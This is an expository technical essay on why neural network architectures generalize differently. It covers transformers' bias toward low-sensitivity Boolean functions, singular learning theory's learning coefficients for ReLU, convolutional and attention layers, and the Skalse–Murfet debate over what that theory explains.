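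Their main theorem concerns a transformer that outputs +1 or −1 and is much wider than it is deep. If we perturb its weights by a small random amount, the mean squared change in its output on very long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For PARITY this bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of always predicting zero. For MAJORITY and FIRST it tends to zero. Solutions for PARITY must therefore be very sharp minima on long inputs, regardless of how they were found.

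Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The sharpness of the PARITY solutions rose steadily with string length. Solutions for the less sensitive functions were orders of magnitude less sharp, and their sharpness hardly rose with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped. These runs also show that a transformer can learn PARITY at this length.

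In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin tested which functions transformers learn when many fit the training data. They drew random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the effect was strongest with the fewest examples. New transformers that fitted the learned functions also had flatter minima than ones that fitted the true functions.

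The theory correctly predicts that PARITY becomes easy if the transformer writes down intermediate results. Each step combines one new bit with the previous parity, so each result depends on only two bits. Sharpness stayed low with these intermediate results, even for strings of about 300 bits. Theories based only on what a transformer can express don't predict this difference, because they allow a transformer to compute PARITY in one pass.

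Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, turn the argument into a statement about the parameter-function map. They consider transformers with randomly drawn weights, of width D and with L layers, and strings of N bits. With probability 1, once N is large enough, at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings have sensitivity zero. The proof shows that the weights that cause strong amplification fill very little volume, so flipping a bit of a given long string almost never changes the output. A function without insensitive strings therefore takes up zero volume in the long run. This is a real bias of the architecture, since a Boolean function drawn uniformly at random has no insensitive strings about 37% of the time.

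The result rules out PARITY for long inputs, but it also rules out FIRST, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. It may apply only to very long inputs. For a transformer with 32 layers and width 4,096, the bound exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches about 535, so the bound can't hold for shorter strings (own calculation). At practical lengths, average sensitivity seems the better guide to which functions transformers learn. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that MAJORITY fills a positive volume, which would be consistent with how easily transformers learn it.

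A preference for insensitive functions can also be harmful. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines training on inputs with random errors but correct labels. Suppose the label is 1 only if three random bits are all 1, and each bit the learner sees has a 30% chance of being wrong. Even when all three observed bits are 1, the label is 1 with probability only 0.7³, or 34%, so the best prediction from noisy inputs is always 0 (own calculation). This constant function has sensitivity zero, compared with an average of 0.75 for the true rule. The paper found that transformers usually fail to recover the true rule in such cases, though they learn several common functions despite the noise. LSTMs also failed, but because they overfit.

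### A convolutional network and a transformer on one task

In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on the same parity task. The network receives a string of 11 bits and must produce 12 outputs: the parity of the first bit, of the first two bits, and so on up to all 11, plus one that is always zero. A run counted as successful if all 12 outputs were right on at least 80% of unseen strings at some point during 120 passes through the training data.

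The convolutional network succeeded in half of its runs with about 349 training examples, and the transformer with about 1,111. The fitted success rate rises from 10% to 90% between about 290 and 430 examples for the convolutional network and between about 630 and 1,970 for the transformer, so the ranges do not overlap (own calculation). Because the examples are drawn at random from only 2,048 possible inputs and can repeat, the convolutional network had been trained on about 16% of all inputs when it reached 50% success, and the transformer on about 42% (own calculation).

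Locality and weight sharing plausibly explain the result. At every position, the same rule determines the output from the previous output and one new bit. A convolutional network can apply this rule repeatedly, and its 16 layers of width-3 filters cover the whole string, whereas the transformer has to learn which positions matter.

But the factor of about three partly reflects the training schedule. Both networks trained in batches of 128, so 120 passes gave 360 updates with 349 examples and 1,080 with 1,111 (own calculation). In a separate experiment, Ma trained transformers for about 4,000 updates on 256 examples, and they predicted the last four outputs almost perfectly on unseen strings. The transformer can therefore learn the rule from fewer than 1,111 examples. The networks also differed in depth, 16 layers against 8, and used the same learning rate rather than separately tuned ones.

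The experiment also isn't a clean test of the sensitivity theory. Its training labels include the parities of all the shorter prefixes, which provide intermediate targets much as written-out steps do. And the theorems don't cover a transformer this narrow, because Kövér and colleagues' bound is below one string at width 16 and 8 layers (own calculation).

The convolutional network stayed accurate after it had learned the task. But in one group of 16 transformer runs on a fixed set of 1,280 examples, every run reached 80% accuracy, fell below 50% and then recovered. A comparison at the end of training could therefore give a different result from Ma's, which uses the best point of each run.

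### Whether real data have the assumed structure

All of these explanations require the target function to have a structure that suits the network. The success of convolutional networks on photographs isn't enough to show that photographs have this structure, because the theory is supposed to explain that success. Sterkenburg and colleagues' complaint about simplicity also applies here, since a preference for local or insensitive functions is useful only if the target function is local or insensitive.

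Favero and colleagues found that smaller filters gave faster learning on CIFAR-10, which is some evidence that the labels depend on local patterns. This adds to the evidence from the success of convolutional networks because it tests a predicted trend in filter size. But it is still an inference about the structure of the data from how well a local learner performs.

Diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise in small steps, also provide evidence that data are hierarchical. If the data come from a grammar with several levels, the theory predicts an abrupt transition during this process. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports finding the transition in both images and language. This evidence for compositional structure is more independent because the prediction doesn't concern classification error. However, the test still uses trained networks, and it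 doesn't show that the class labels people care about correlate with small features, which learning in the Random Hierarchy Model requires.

Cagnetta and colleagues also tried to connect their formula with CIFAR-10. For ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, it predicts that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them. With four levels, the range would be about 6,000 to 500,000 (own calculation), so the agreement is weak evidence.

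Hahn and Rofin say that transformers' bias toward low sensitivity helps only to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity. They cite earlier work that measured the sensitivity of language tasks, and caution that their theorems don't by themselves imply good generalization on real data.

We can also describe the fit between an architecture and a target without naming a structure such as locality. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) treats the architecture as a prior P(f) over functions and finds that this prior follows Zipf's law, meaning that a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank when functions are ordered from most to least probable. Mingard describes the pattern as universal and proves that such a prior is necessary for efficient learning. If the pattern holds for both good and bad architectures, then they must perform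 differently on a dataset because they rank the target differently.

A target's rank moderately affects how many examples are needed. For functions of 11 bits under Zipf's law, a target of rank R has a probability of about 1/(1,420R). The functions that have an error above 10% but still fit n random examples have a total prior probability of at most 0.9ⁿ. This bound falls below the target's own probability at about 135 examples if R is a thousand, and at about 330 if R is a trillion (own calculation). An architecture that ranks the target a billion times lower can therefore need only two to three times as many examples.

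## Learning coefficients of convolutional networks and transformers

Mathematicians have not derived an exact learning coefficient λ for any complete convolutional network or transformer used in practice. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) describes explicit coefficients for neural networks as scarce. There are upper bounds for deep ReLU and convolutional networks, and exact values for parts of transformers under strong assumptions. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

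The exact results cover simpler models. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) deals with deep linear networks and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial loss with two parameters. They applied it to small networks that use powers as activations and repeat the same weights in every layer. In these networks λ can fall as depth increases, as it does in linear networks.

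### Spare neurons and layers in ReLU networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) give the main result for deep networks in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*. They assume that a ReLU network generated the data, with Gaussian noise added, and that the learner is another ReLU network with at least as many layers and neurons. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the generating network, however large the learner is.

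For example, suppose a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each generates labels for the seven-bit strings. This network has 40 parameters, so λ is at most 20 for the 2,001-parameter learner, compared with about 1,000 for a regular model of that size (own calculation).

The proof bounds λ by counting the weights that must be set precisely. It constructs a set of weight settings whose excess loss is at most a constant divided by n, then measures the set's volume. Each weight that must lie within about 1/√n of some value multiplies the volume by 1/√n, which adds ½ to the bound, while a weight that can vary over a fixed range adds nothing.

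The learner has to copy the generating network's weights precisely, but the weights in its spare neurons and layers can take many values. The ReLUs that feed a spare neuron never output negative numbers, so if its incoming weights and bias are negative, it always outputs zero and its outgoing weights have no effect. A spare layer with positive weights and biases never triggers the ReLU's cut-off, so it only applies a matrix and a shift, which the output layer can undo.

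The first hidden layer needs separate treatment because the raw inputs can be negative. If the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias keeps a spare neuron's output at zero. For unbounded inputs, the theorem adds ½ to the bound for every connection from a spare neuron in this layer to a neuron in the next layer that the generating network uses. This extra term seems unnecessary for Gaussian inputs. A neuron with bias −1 and an incoming weight vector shorter than 1/√(2 log n) has a mean squared output below 1/n, and keeping the vector that short raises the free energy only by a multiple of log log n (own calculation).

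This method works for ReLU networks even though they are not analytic, but it gives only an upper bound on the free energy, λ log n plus a constant. Nagayasu and Watanabe bound the generalization error by λ/n only by assuming that it has an expansion of the usual form. Without that assumption, the free energy bound still limits the sum of the expected errors at all sample sizes below n, because that sum equals the excess free energy (own calculation).

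The constant can be large, and it grows with the size of the learner. In the seven-bit example, switching off all the spare neurons in this way fixes the signs of 444 weights and biases. Under a symmetric prior, this adds about 308 nats to the bound, while guessing all 64 training labels with a fair coin gives a total log loss of only 44 nats (own calculation). The bound is therefore too loose to be useful at 64 examples, though there may be other ways to make the spare neurons harmless that add less.

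The theorem also applies when no ReLU network represents the true distribution exactly, provided the Kullback-Leibler divergence between that distribution and some small network's is much less than 1/n. Nobody knows how large such a network would have to be for photographs, so the theorem doesn't give a number for CIFAR-10.

With smooth activations, a spare neuron can't be switched off over a whole range of weights. If its contribution is a·tanh(bx) and the true contribution is zero, the loss near a = b = 0 is proportional to a²b², so this neuron alone has λ = ½ (own calculation). *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds for networks with one hidden layer and any analytic activation. In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026), the bound for a wide network with M inputs and H hidden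 neurons does depend on width, growing as H^(M/(M+1)). For 10,000 neurons and one output, it is about 71 with one input and about 7,200 with ten, still far below half the parameter count, which is 10,000 and 55,000 respectively, ignoring biases (own calculation).

### Convolutional networks and skip connections

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, extended the counting argument to image classifiers. Their networks have convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and ReLUs, followed by global average pooling and fully connected layers that output class probabilities. Zero padding keeps the image the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are bounded, and a smaller network of the same kind generated the labels.

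Spare filters add nothing to the bound, for the same reason as spare neurons. Spare layers are different. In the proof for plain networks, a spare convolutional layer has to copy its input, so each filter's central weight for its own channel must be close to 1 and the other weights close to 0. If the generating network has d* parameters and H filters in its last convolutional layer, this gives

λ ≤ ½ [ d* + (number of spare layers) × (9H² + H) ].

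With H = 64, every spare layer adds 18,464 to the bound (own calculation).

A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The network can then switch off a spare block and let the signal travel along the connection, so no weight inside the block has to be precise. The bound becomes d*/2, whatever the learner's depth. (The paper's introduction and conclusion state the two cases the wrong way round.)

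These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that skip connections lower λ. The growth without skip connections also depends on how the network handles the edges of the image. Suppose the filters wrap around the edges instead of padding them with zeros, and the spare layers have positive weights and biases, so the ReLUs pass everything through. Averaging a convolved image over all positions then gives a fixed mixture of the averages of its input channels, which the next fully connected layer can undo. All the spare weights can vary over a range, so λ is at most d*/2 even without skip connections. With zero padding this no longer works exactly, but the filters' central weights and the biases can still vary, which reduces the number of parameters that must be set precisely in each spare layer from 9H² + H to 8H² (own calculation).

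### A test on 4 × 4 images

Nagayasu and Watanabe tested their bounds on artificial 4 × 4 images in two classes. They trained a network with one convolutional layer of two filters and used its output probabilities as the true distribution. This network has 26 parameters, so d*/2 is 13. The learning models had four filters per layer and one, two or three convolutional layers.

For each learner, they drew 1,000 samples from the posterior by Langevin dynamics, averaged the predictions, and measured the error on 10,000 test images. They repeated this ten times. If the λ/n law holds, n times the test error should be close to λ and therefore no greater than the bound. The table gives their results, with standard errors in brackets.

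| Convolutional layers | Skip connections | n × test error | Bound on λ | Half the learner's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| 2 | no | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| 3 | no | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| 2 | yes | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| 3 | yes | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

All five errors are well below what a regular model with the same number of parameters would give, but three exceed the bound. They exceed it by 1.6 standard errors for the one-layer network, 2.2 for the three-layer network with skip connections and 3.2 for the three-layer network without them (own calculation). Chance could easily explain the smallest excess but probably not the largest.

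One possible cause is the sample size n. The bound applies only to the error's leading term for large n, and at finite n the neglected terms can push the error above it. The paper doesn't report n and gives only one result per network, so we can't check whether the error falls as 1/n.

Sampling error is another likely cause. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the odd result that two plain layers did better than one to slow convergence. The prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 100. The sampler took about 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. If the noise variance per step equals the learning rate, a weight that the data don't constrain would typically move only about 32 (own calculation), so the samples would not cover the full range of weights in the theorem's average.

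The skip-connection theorem also does not seem to fit the networks in this test. Each connection spans a single convolutional layer whose output is added to the signal, so negative weights in that layer would subtract from the signal instead of leaving it unchanged. The argument works if the block contains an earlier layer that can be switched off. For these networks, the counting method gives bounds of 29 for two layers and 45 for three, with or without skip connections (own calculation). The result of 15.6 then no longer violates its bound, while 58.4 exceeds its bound by more than before. The large difference between the two results may therefore reflect how well the sampler explored each network rather than a difference in λ.

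### Exact values for parts of a transformer

An attention head scores how relevant position j is to position i by computing h_iᵀABᵀh_j, where h_i and h_j are vectors of length d that represent the two positions. The query matrix A and the key matrix B are both d × k. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, derived the learning coefficient λ for these two matrices in a transformer that operates on graphs. The rest of the network stays frozen, and the head learns to reproduce the attention pattern of a teacher head with the same design.

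If the teacher's product ABᵀ has the full rank k,

λ = (2dk − k²)/2.

The head has 2dk parameters. Multiplying A by any invertible k × k matrix and B by the transpose of its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so k² directions are flat. The derivation assumes that every change in the product affects the network's outputs on the data. Varadarajan and colleagues stress that this has to be checked for each dataset and frozen network, since the architecture alone doesn't ensure it.

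For d = 768 and k = 64, common sizes in language models, λ is 47,104, only 4% below half the parameter count. λ is smaller if the teacher's product has a lower rank. Aoyagi's formula for linear networks then gives 27,000 at rank 8 and 24,064 at rank 0 (own calculation). Even at rank 0, where the correct scores are all equal, the two matrices have about half the λ of a regular model, whereas spare ReLU neurons can add nothing to λ.

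A similar formula appears in low-rank adaptation, a popular way to fine-tune large models. The method keeps an m × d weight matrix fixed and trains only an added product BA of rank at most r. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, analysed one such layer, assuming that the network's output changes linearly with the added matrix. The effect of an update on the output then depends on the activations entering the layer and how sensitive the output is to changes at that layer.

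If these signals vary enough across the data to reveal every relevant low-rank update, and the true update has rank r, then λ = r(m + d − r)/2. If some updates don't change the output for any input, λ can be lower. In the smallest example, a 2 × 2 matrix with r = 1, λ is 1.5 when the data reveal all four entries of the update and 1 when they reveal all but one off-diagonal entry. Two layers of the same size can therefore have different coefficients because of the frozen network around them.

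Ferry and colleagues checked this on synthetic data, using the signals from a frozen random ReLU network. When the true update had the same rank as the trained one, their estimates matched the value predicted from curvature alone. These estimates were below the formula's value, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. When the true rank was 1 and the trained rank was 8, the estimates were far above the curvature prediction but still below the formula's value. Higher-order terms of the loss therefore contributed measurably to λ, and the Hessian would have missed this contribution.

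They also adapted a fully connected network and a small transformer from upright handwritten digits to rotated ones, training one layer at a time on 500 images. The estimates were again far below the formula's values and differed between layers in both architectures. In the fully connected network, they fell from the first hidden layer to the last. The linear approximation was good early in fine-tuning, but by the end its error was about as large as the change it approximated, so the theory covers only updates close to the pretrained weights.

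The largest test used RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers, on 512 pairs of sentences whose similarity it had to score. With r = 8, the formula gives 6,112 for each layer, but all the estimates were below 256. As with the seven-bit strings, the number of examples limits the number of curved directions. Here there are at most 512, which together contribute at most 256 to λ, the same as a lookup table (own calculation). The low estimates may therefore reflect the number of sentence pairs more than what the pretrained transformer has learned.

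### The coefficient of a single attention head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated a learning coefficient for each head of a two-layer, attention-only transformer trained on text. They used the standard LLC estimator but restricted its random walk to one head's weights, keeping all the others frozen. The resulting coefficient measures how fast the volume of low-loss settings for that head shrinks as the loss tolerance is tightened.

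The learning coefficients of attention heads with different functions followed different curves during training. Grouping the curves by shape alone reproduced the types that the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same continuation will follow. The second layer's induction heads and bracket-matching head ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorized many common token sequences ended with higher ones. This fits the interpretation of the learning coefficient λ as the information needed to specify a solution.

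The coefficient also depends on the data used to measure it. Two induction heads had nearly identical values on the full training distribution, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn and checked which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, these predictions more often involved punctuation and syntax, which supports the idea that it had specialized.

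We can't add these values up to get the coefficient of the whole network. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)², each weight has λ = ½ when the other is frozen, but the pair also has λ = ½, not 1. For w₁²w₂² at the origin, each weight has λ = 0 when the other is frozen, but the pair has λ = ½ (own calculation). Head coefficients are useful for studying what the parts of one transformer do, but we can't use them to tell whether the whole transformer has a lower λ than another architecture.

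### Comparing measurements across architectures

Such a comparison needs estimates for whole networks trained on the same data, and the networks should have the same loss. With 50,000 training examples, a difference of 0.01 nats in the loss at the solution matters as much as a difference of 500 in λ (own calculation). A network may have a higher LLC because it has learned more of the structure in the data, as the hexagon solution did in the toy autoencoder. Stopping the better network early would equalize the losses, but its weights may then be far from a minimum. Cai found that the estimates can be meaningless there.

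Choosing the sampler settings is harder. Cullen and colleagues note that a larger nβ keeps the walk closer to the solution, which makes the estimate less biased but noisier. If nβ is too small, the walk can cross into another basin. They prefer a weak prior that matches the weight decay used in training, but different architectures often train with different weight decay, so following this advice can mean using different settings for each architecture.

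Using identical settings doesn't remove the problem, because the estimates can still misrank solutions whose curvatures differ, and weight sharing changes the curvatures. For example, a convolutional layer might use one filter weight at 1,024 positions, while a locally connected layer has a separate weight at each position. If the positions don't interact and the loss has curvature h along each separate weight, it has curvature 1,024h along the shared one. The true coefficients are 512 for the separate weights and ½ for the shared weight. If nβh is a tenth of the pull strength γ, the expected estimates are about 47 and 0.5, which gives a ratio of 94 instead of the true 1,024 (own calculation).

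The true value isn't known for a convolutional network or a transformer, so it can't be used to detect such distortions. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee the accuracy of their estimates, but they have reason to trust how the estimates rank two attention heads. The same reason doesn't necessarily apply to networks with different parametrizations. Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on linear networks showed that a sampler's error depends on how degenerate the solution is, so a comparison could be wrong if two architectures tend to reach solutions that differ in degeneracy. Adaptive samplers overestimated the LLC at typical solutions in those tests, and they are already used for language models, for example in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025).

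The theoretical bounds don't help much with calibration. They apply to the global λ, so an LLC estimate above them isn't necessarily wrong. Repeating the measurement over a range of settings would be more informative. Ferry and colleagues partly do this. They sample at 12 values of β, using a Langevin method that corrects step errors, and report how much the estimate depends on the range of β they fit.

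Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study from 2024 to 2026 that tests whether the LLC tracks test error across architectures, though one may exist elsewhere. Among the closest experiments, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) varies properties other than architecture. It reports lower LLC estimates for networks trained on a narrower range of inputs, and a roughly quadratic relation between the estimate and the rank of a network's weight matrices. Ferry and colleagues measured the LLC for a fully connected network and a transformer on the same digits, but only for one adapted layer at a time, and they didn't compare the estimates with test error.

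## Whether a low learning coefficient can explain an architecture's advantage

Nobody can yet measure the learning coefficient λ reliably enough to compare a real convolutional network with a real transformer. In linear models, though, we can calculate λ by counting the weights, so we can compare a convolution with a full matrix exactly and see how much of the convolution's advantage λ explains.

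### A convolution against a full matrix

Suppose 16 independent standard Gaussian inputs form a ring. Each of 16 outputs is a weighted sum of the input at its position and that input's two neighbours, with the same three weights everywhere, plus noise of variance 1. Three linear learners can express this map. A full 16 × 16 matrix has 256 weights and λ = 128, a locally connected layer has three separate weights per output and λ = 24, and a circular convolution of width 3 has three weights in total and λ = 1.5. At 1,000 examples, λ/n is 0.128, 0.024 and 0.0015 nats respectively (own calculation). After subtracting the noise, L0 is zero for all three, so λ explains the whole difference between them.

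Suppose the true map is not exactly a convolution. If its 256 entries differ from those of the nearest convolution by about 0.028 on average, that convolution has an L0 of 0.1 nats, while the full matrix still has an L0 of zero. The table gives L0 + λ/n in nats (own calculation).

| Examples | Full matrix | Convolution, exact fit | Convolution, misfit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.0075 | 0.108 |
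| 1,000 | 0.128 | 0.0015 | 0.102 |
| 1,265 | 0.101 | 0.0012 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.00015 | 0.100 |

The full matrix predicts better than the other model beyond about 1,265 examples. Calculating its error exactly, with a flat prior, moves this point by fewer than ten examples. A Bayesian who chooses between the two models by their free energy switches to the full matrix much later, at about 11,900 examples when only the leading terms are used, because the free energy adds up the errors at all smaller sample sizes (own calculation).

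The convolution's λ doesn't depend on whether the convolution suits the data. If each output instead copies the input eight positions away, no filter of width 3 helps, and the best one is zero. L0 is then 8 nats, but λ is still 1.5 (own calculation). In this comparison, λ/n is the loss added by estimating the weights, and L0 measures how badly the architecture fits the data. A low λ explains the convolution's advantage only together with the separate fact that the true map is close to a convolution.

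In singular networks the two terms are harder to separate, because λ also depends on the target. If two networks can both express the true function, L0 is zero for both, and any difference in how well they suit the data has to appear in λ/n or the smaller terms. This may be roughly true of Inception and the fully connected network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although fitting all the training photographs doesn't prove that L0 is zero. If their L0 is equal, each nat of difference in test loss at 50,000 examples requires a difference of 50,000 in λ. Half their parameter counts, the upper limits on λ, are 824,701 and 867,589, so a difference that large is possible, but the counts are not evidence that it exists (own calculation).

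### Skalse's argument

Joar Skalse's 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that the theory cannot explain generalization. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand how a learner generalizes, we must understand its inductive bias.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner with parameters depends on its prior over the parameters and its parameter-function map.
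3. Singular learning theory abstracts from both.
4. Therefore the theory cannot explain generalization.

The first premise holds when there are too few examples to rule out the bad functions, which is the case Skalse cares about. The second premise follows from Bayes' theorem, since the prior and the map together determine the probability P(f) of each function before training.

The third is true of Watanabe's theorem but not of λ. The theorem holds for any analytic model and any smooth, positive prior, so it contains nothing specific to neural networks. But to apply it, we have to calculate λ from the excess loss K, and K depends on the map. A product of two 10 × 10 matrices and a single 10 × 10 matrix express the same functions but can have different λ. The volume V(t) is also the prior probability that random weights give a function within t of the truth, so λ describes how P(f), which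 Skalse wants to study, behaves near the true function. One commenter on the post made a similar point.

So Skalse's conclusion doesn't follow if we combine the theorem with a calculation of λ for a particular network and dataset. But nobody has done that calculation for photographs, and I think Skalse is right about what the theory has explained so far.

Skalse prefers an explanation like that of Valle Pérez and colleagues, in which the parameter-function map gives exponentially more weight settings to simple functions and SGD samples roughly at random from the settings that fit the data. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, sets out the same two hypotheses and adds that a bias towards simplicity helps only if the data are simple too. MNIST images have 784 pixels but an estimated effective dimension of about 15, which is some evidence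 that the data are simple.

For a network that outputs hard labels, this explanation involves the constant term of the free energy rather than the term containing λ. A function with positive prior probability fills a positive volume of weights, so V(t) stops shrinking at P(f) and λ is zero. The excess free energy then approaches −log P(f) (own calculation). Louis presents a bound on the error of roughly −log P(S)/n, where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S. If the true function has a prior probability of one in a million, the bound is at most 0.22 for 64 examples, leaving out the confidence term (own calculation).

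But this explanation doesn't rank architectures either, as another commenter objected. The theorem behind it limits the prior probability of a function of complexity k to at most about 2⁻ᵏ. This limit applies to any map with a short description, including the map for fitting polynomials. It keeps complex functions improbable but doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is probable. Louis gives the example of some deep networks with tanh activations and large starting weights, where the bias towards simplicity fades although the theorem still holds.

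Skalse also objects that the theory concerns infinite data, where classical learning theory already explains generalization. The classical result in the post requires on the order of D/ε² examples to get within ε of the best achievable error, where D is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the model can label in every possible way. For the network on seven-bit strings, D is close to 128, so ε = 0.1 requires about 12,800 examples, a hundred times the number of possible strings (own calculation). The classical result covers the worst case over all targets, whereas λ can vary with the target, so λ/n is not just a weaker version of it. Murfet replied that whether the large-n formulas work at practical sample sizes is an empirical question, and that they had worked surprisingly well in small experiments.

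A further objection is that the most singular points may not dominate the posterior. Skalse's example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on the same cross as x²y² but isn't analytic. With a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, the region within 0.1 of the centre in both coordinates holds about 10% of the posterior at any large n. For x²y², it holds about 42% at a million examples, and the remainder shrinks only as 1/log n (own calculation). Skalse is right that analyticity matters here, but the posterior concentrates slowly even for the analytic loss.

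### What Murfet and Skalse conceded

Murfet accepted much of the criticism. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he said that the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterized models can generalize at all, though the large-n limit, the link between Bayesian learning and SGD, and the condition of relatively finite variance still need justification. He said that existing results are far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. The theory doesn't yet include an account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or a definition of "natural".

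He did claim that it reduces the second question to a more specific one. The average error of single weight settings drawn from the posterior is approximately

L0 + (λ + ν)/n,

where ν, the singular fluctuation, is half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, summed over the training examples. We can then ask why L0, λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data. In a regular model that contains the truth, ν equals λ, so single draws have twice the excess error of the averaged prediction. In the comparison above, the full matrix would then overtake the convolution at about 2,530 examples rather than 1,265 (own calculation).

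The value of this reduction depends on whether we can find λ and ν without first measuring the error. We can for the 16-input convolution, so λ gives a real explanation there. For an image network, it would be circular to infer a low λ from good generalization and then use it to explain that generalization.

Skalse agreed that the reduction is relevant and not trivial, and that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. Skalse didn't think the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning was a serious problem, but Murfet was more concerned about it. Both expected the theory to be more useful for studying sudden changes during training. Murfet agreed that some introductory posts had led readers to think the theory explained more about generalization than it does. They still disagreed about what to study next, with Skalse favouring the parameter-function map.

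### The polynomial example and a repair

To show that low λ need not mean simple, Skalse describes a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The training set is the single point (1, 1). Skalse claims that the solution x⁴ has a lower λ than the constant solution 1, and that the learner therefore prefers the more complex function. An earlier version of the post, which Murfet first answered, attached the products to the powers in the opposite order, with θ₁ as the constant term.

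The claim about λ is wrong in both versions. With squared error and at least five distinct input values, K is equivalent to the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so the contributions to λ add. A coefficient whose true value is not zero contributes ½, because the parameters that produce it form a smooth surface. A coefficient whose true value is zero also contributes ½, but its term is the square of a product of k parameters and has multiplicity k. So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial, the same as for an ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients, and only the multiplicity m differs (own calculation).

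| Target | λ | m, current version | m, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 11 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0 | 5/2 | 11 | 11 |

A higher m lowers the free energy, which favours x⁴ in the current version and the constant in the earlier one. The difference is 4 log log n, or about 9.5 nats at 50,000 examples (own calculation).

None of this applies to a training set with one example. In that case the learner does prefer x⁴, as Skalse says, but because of the prior rather than λ. With standard Gaussian priors in the current version, coefficients within 0.1 of those of x⁴ are about 40 times as probable as coefficients within 0.1 of those of the constant 1, because a product of five Gaussians is rarely close to 1 (own calculation).

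A smaller model makes Skalse's point properly. Take a single weight u and let

f(x) = (1 − u³)x⁴.

If the true function is x⁴, the solution is u = 0, the loss is proportional to u⁶ and λ is 1/6. If the true function is 0, the solution is u = 1. Near u = 1, the factor 1 − u³ is approximately proportional to u − 1, so the loss is quadratic and λ is 1/2 (own calculation). The zero function is simpler by any ordinary standard, but its λ is three times as high.

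We can give any function a low λ by choosing the parameterization. For example, we can write each coefficient of a quartic polynomial as a chosen value plus the cube of a weight. The polynomial with the chosen values then has λ = 5/6, while any polynomial that differs from it in all five coefficients has λ = 5/2. A uniform prior on the weights becomes a prior on the coefficients with a sharp spike at the chosen values (own calculation), so the choice of architecture has put a guess about the answer into the prior.

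The λ/n law still holds in these models. If the truth is x⁴, the one-weight learner has a third of the excess error it has when the truth is 0. Low λ explains why this learner predicts x⁴ well, but it doesn't show whether the world contains targets like x⁴.

The same model shows how sensitive λ is to small changes in the target. If the true function is 0.999x⁴, the solution is u = 0.1, where the loss is quadratic, so λ is ½ rather than 1/6. With inputs of ±1 and noise of variance 1, it takes about a million examples to distinguish 0.999 from 1. With fewer, the learner behaves much as if λ were still 1/6 (own calculation). Dmitry Vaintrob raises this problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, arguing that the theory's formula requires an exact singularity and that its errors at finite sample sizes could be enormous in high-dimensional networks.

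### Hoogland's relative coefficients

Jesse Hoogland replied to Skalse that the polynomial model is a poor stand-in for a neural network, because its redundancies are much the same everywhere in the weight space, whereas those of a neural network depend on the function. For instance, a ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and moving this hidden kink along the line doesn't change the function. A real kink adds 1 to the local λ because both its position and its change of slope must be right, while a hidden one typically adds ½ (own calculation). Functions with fewer pieces therefore tend to have a lower λ.

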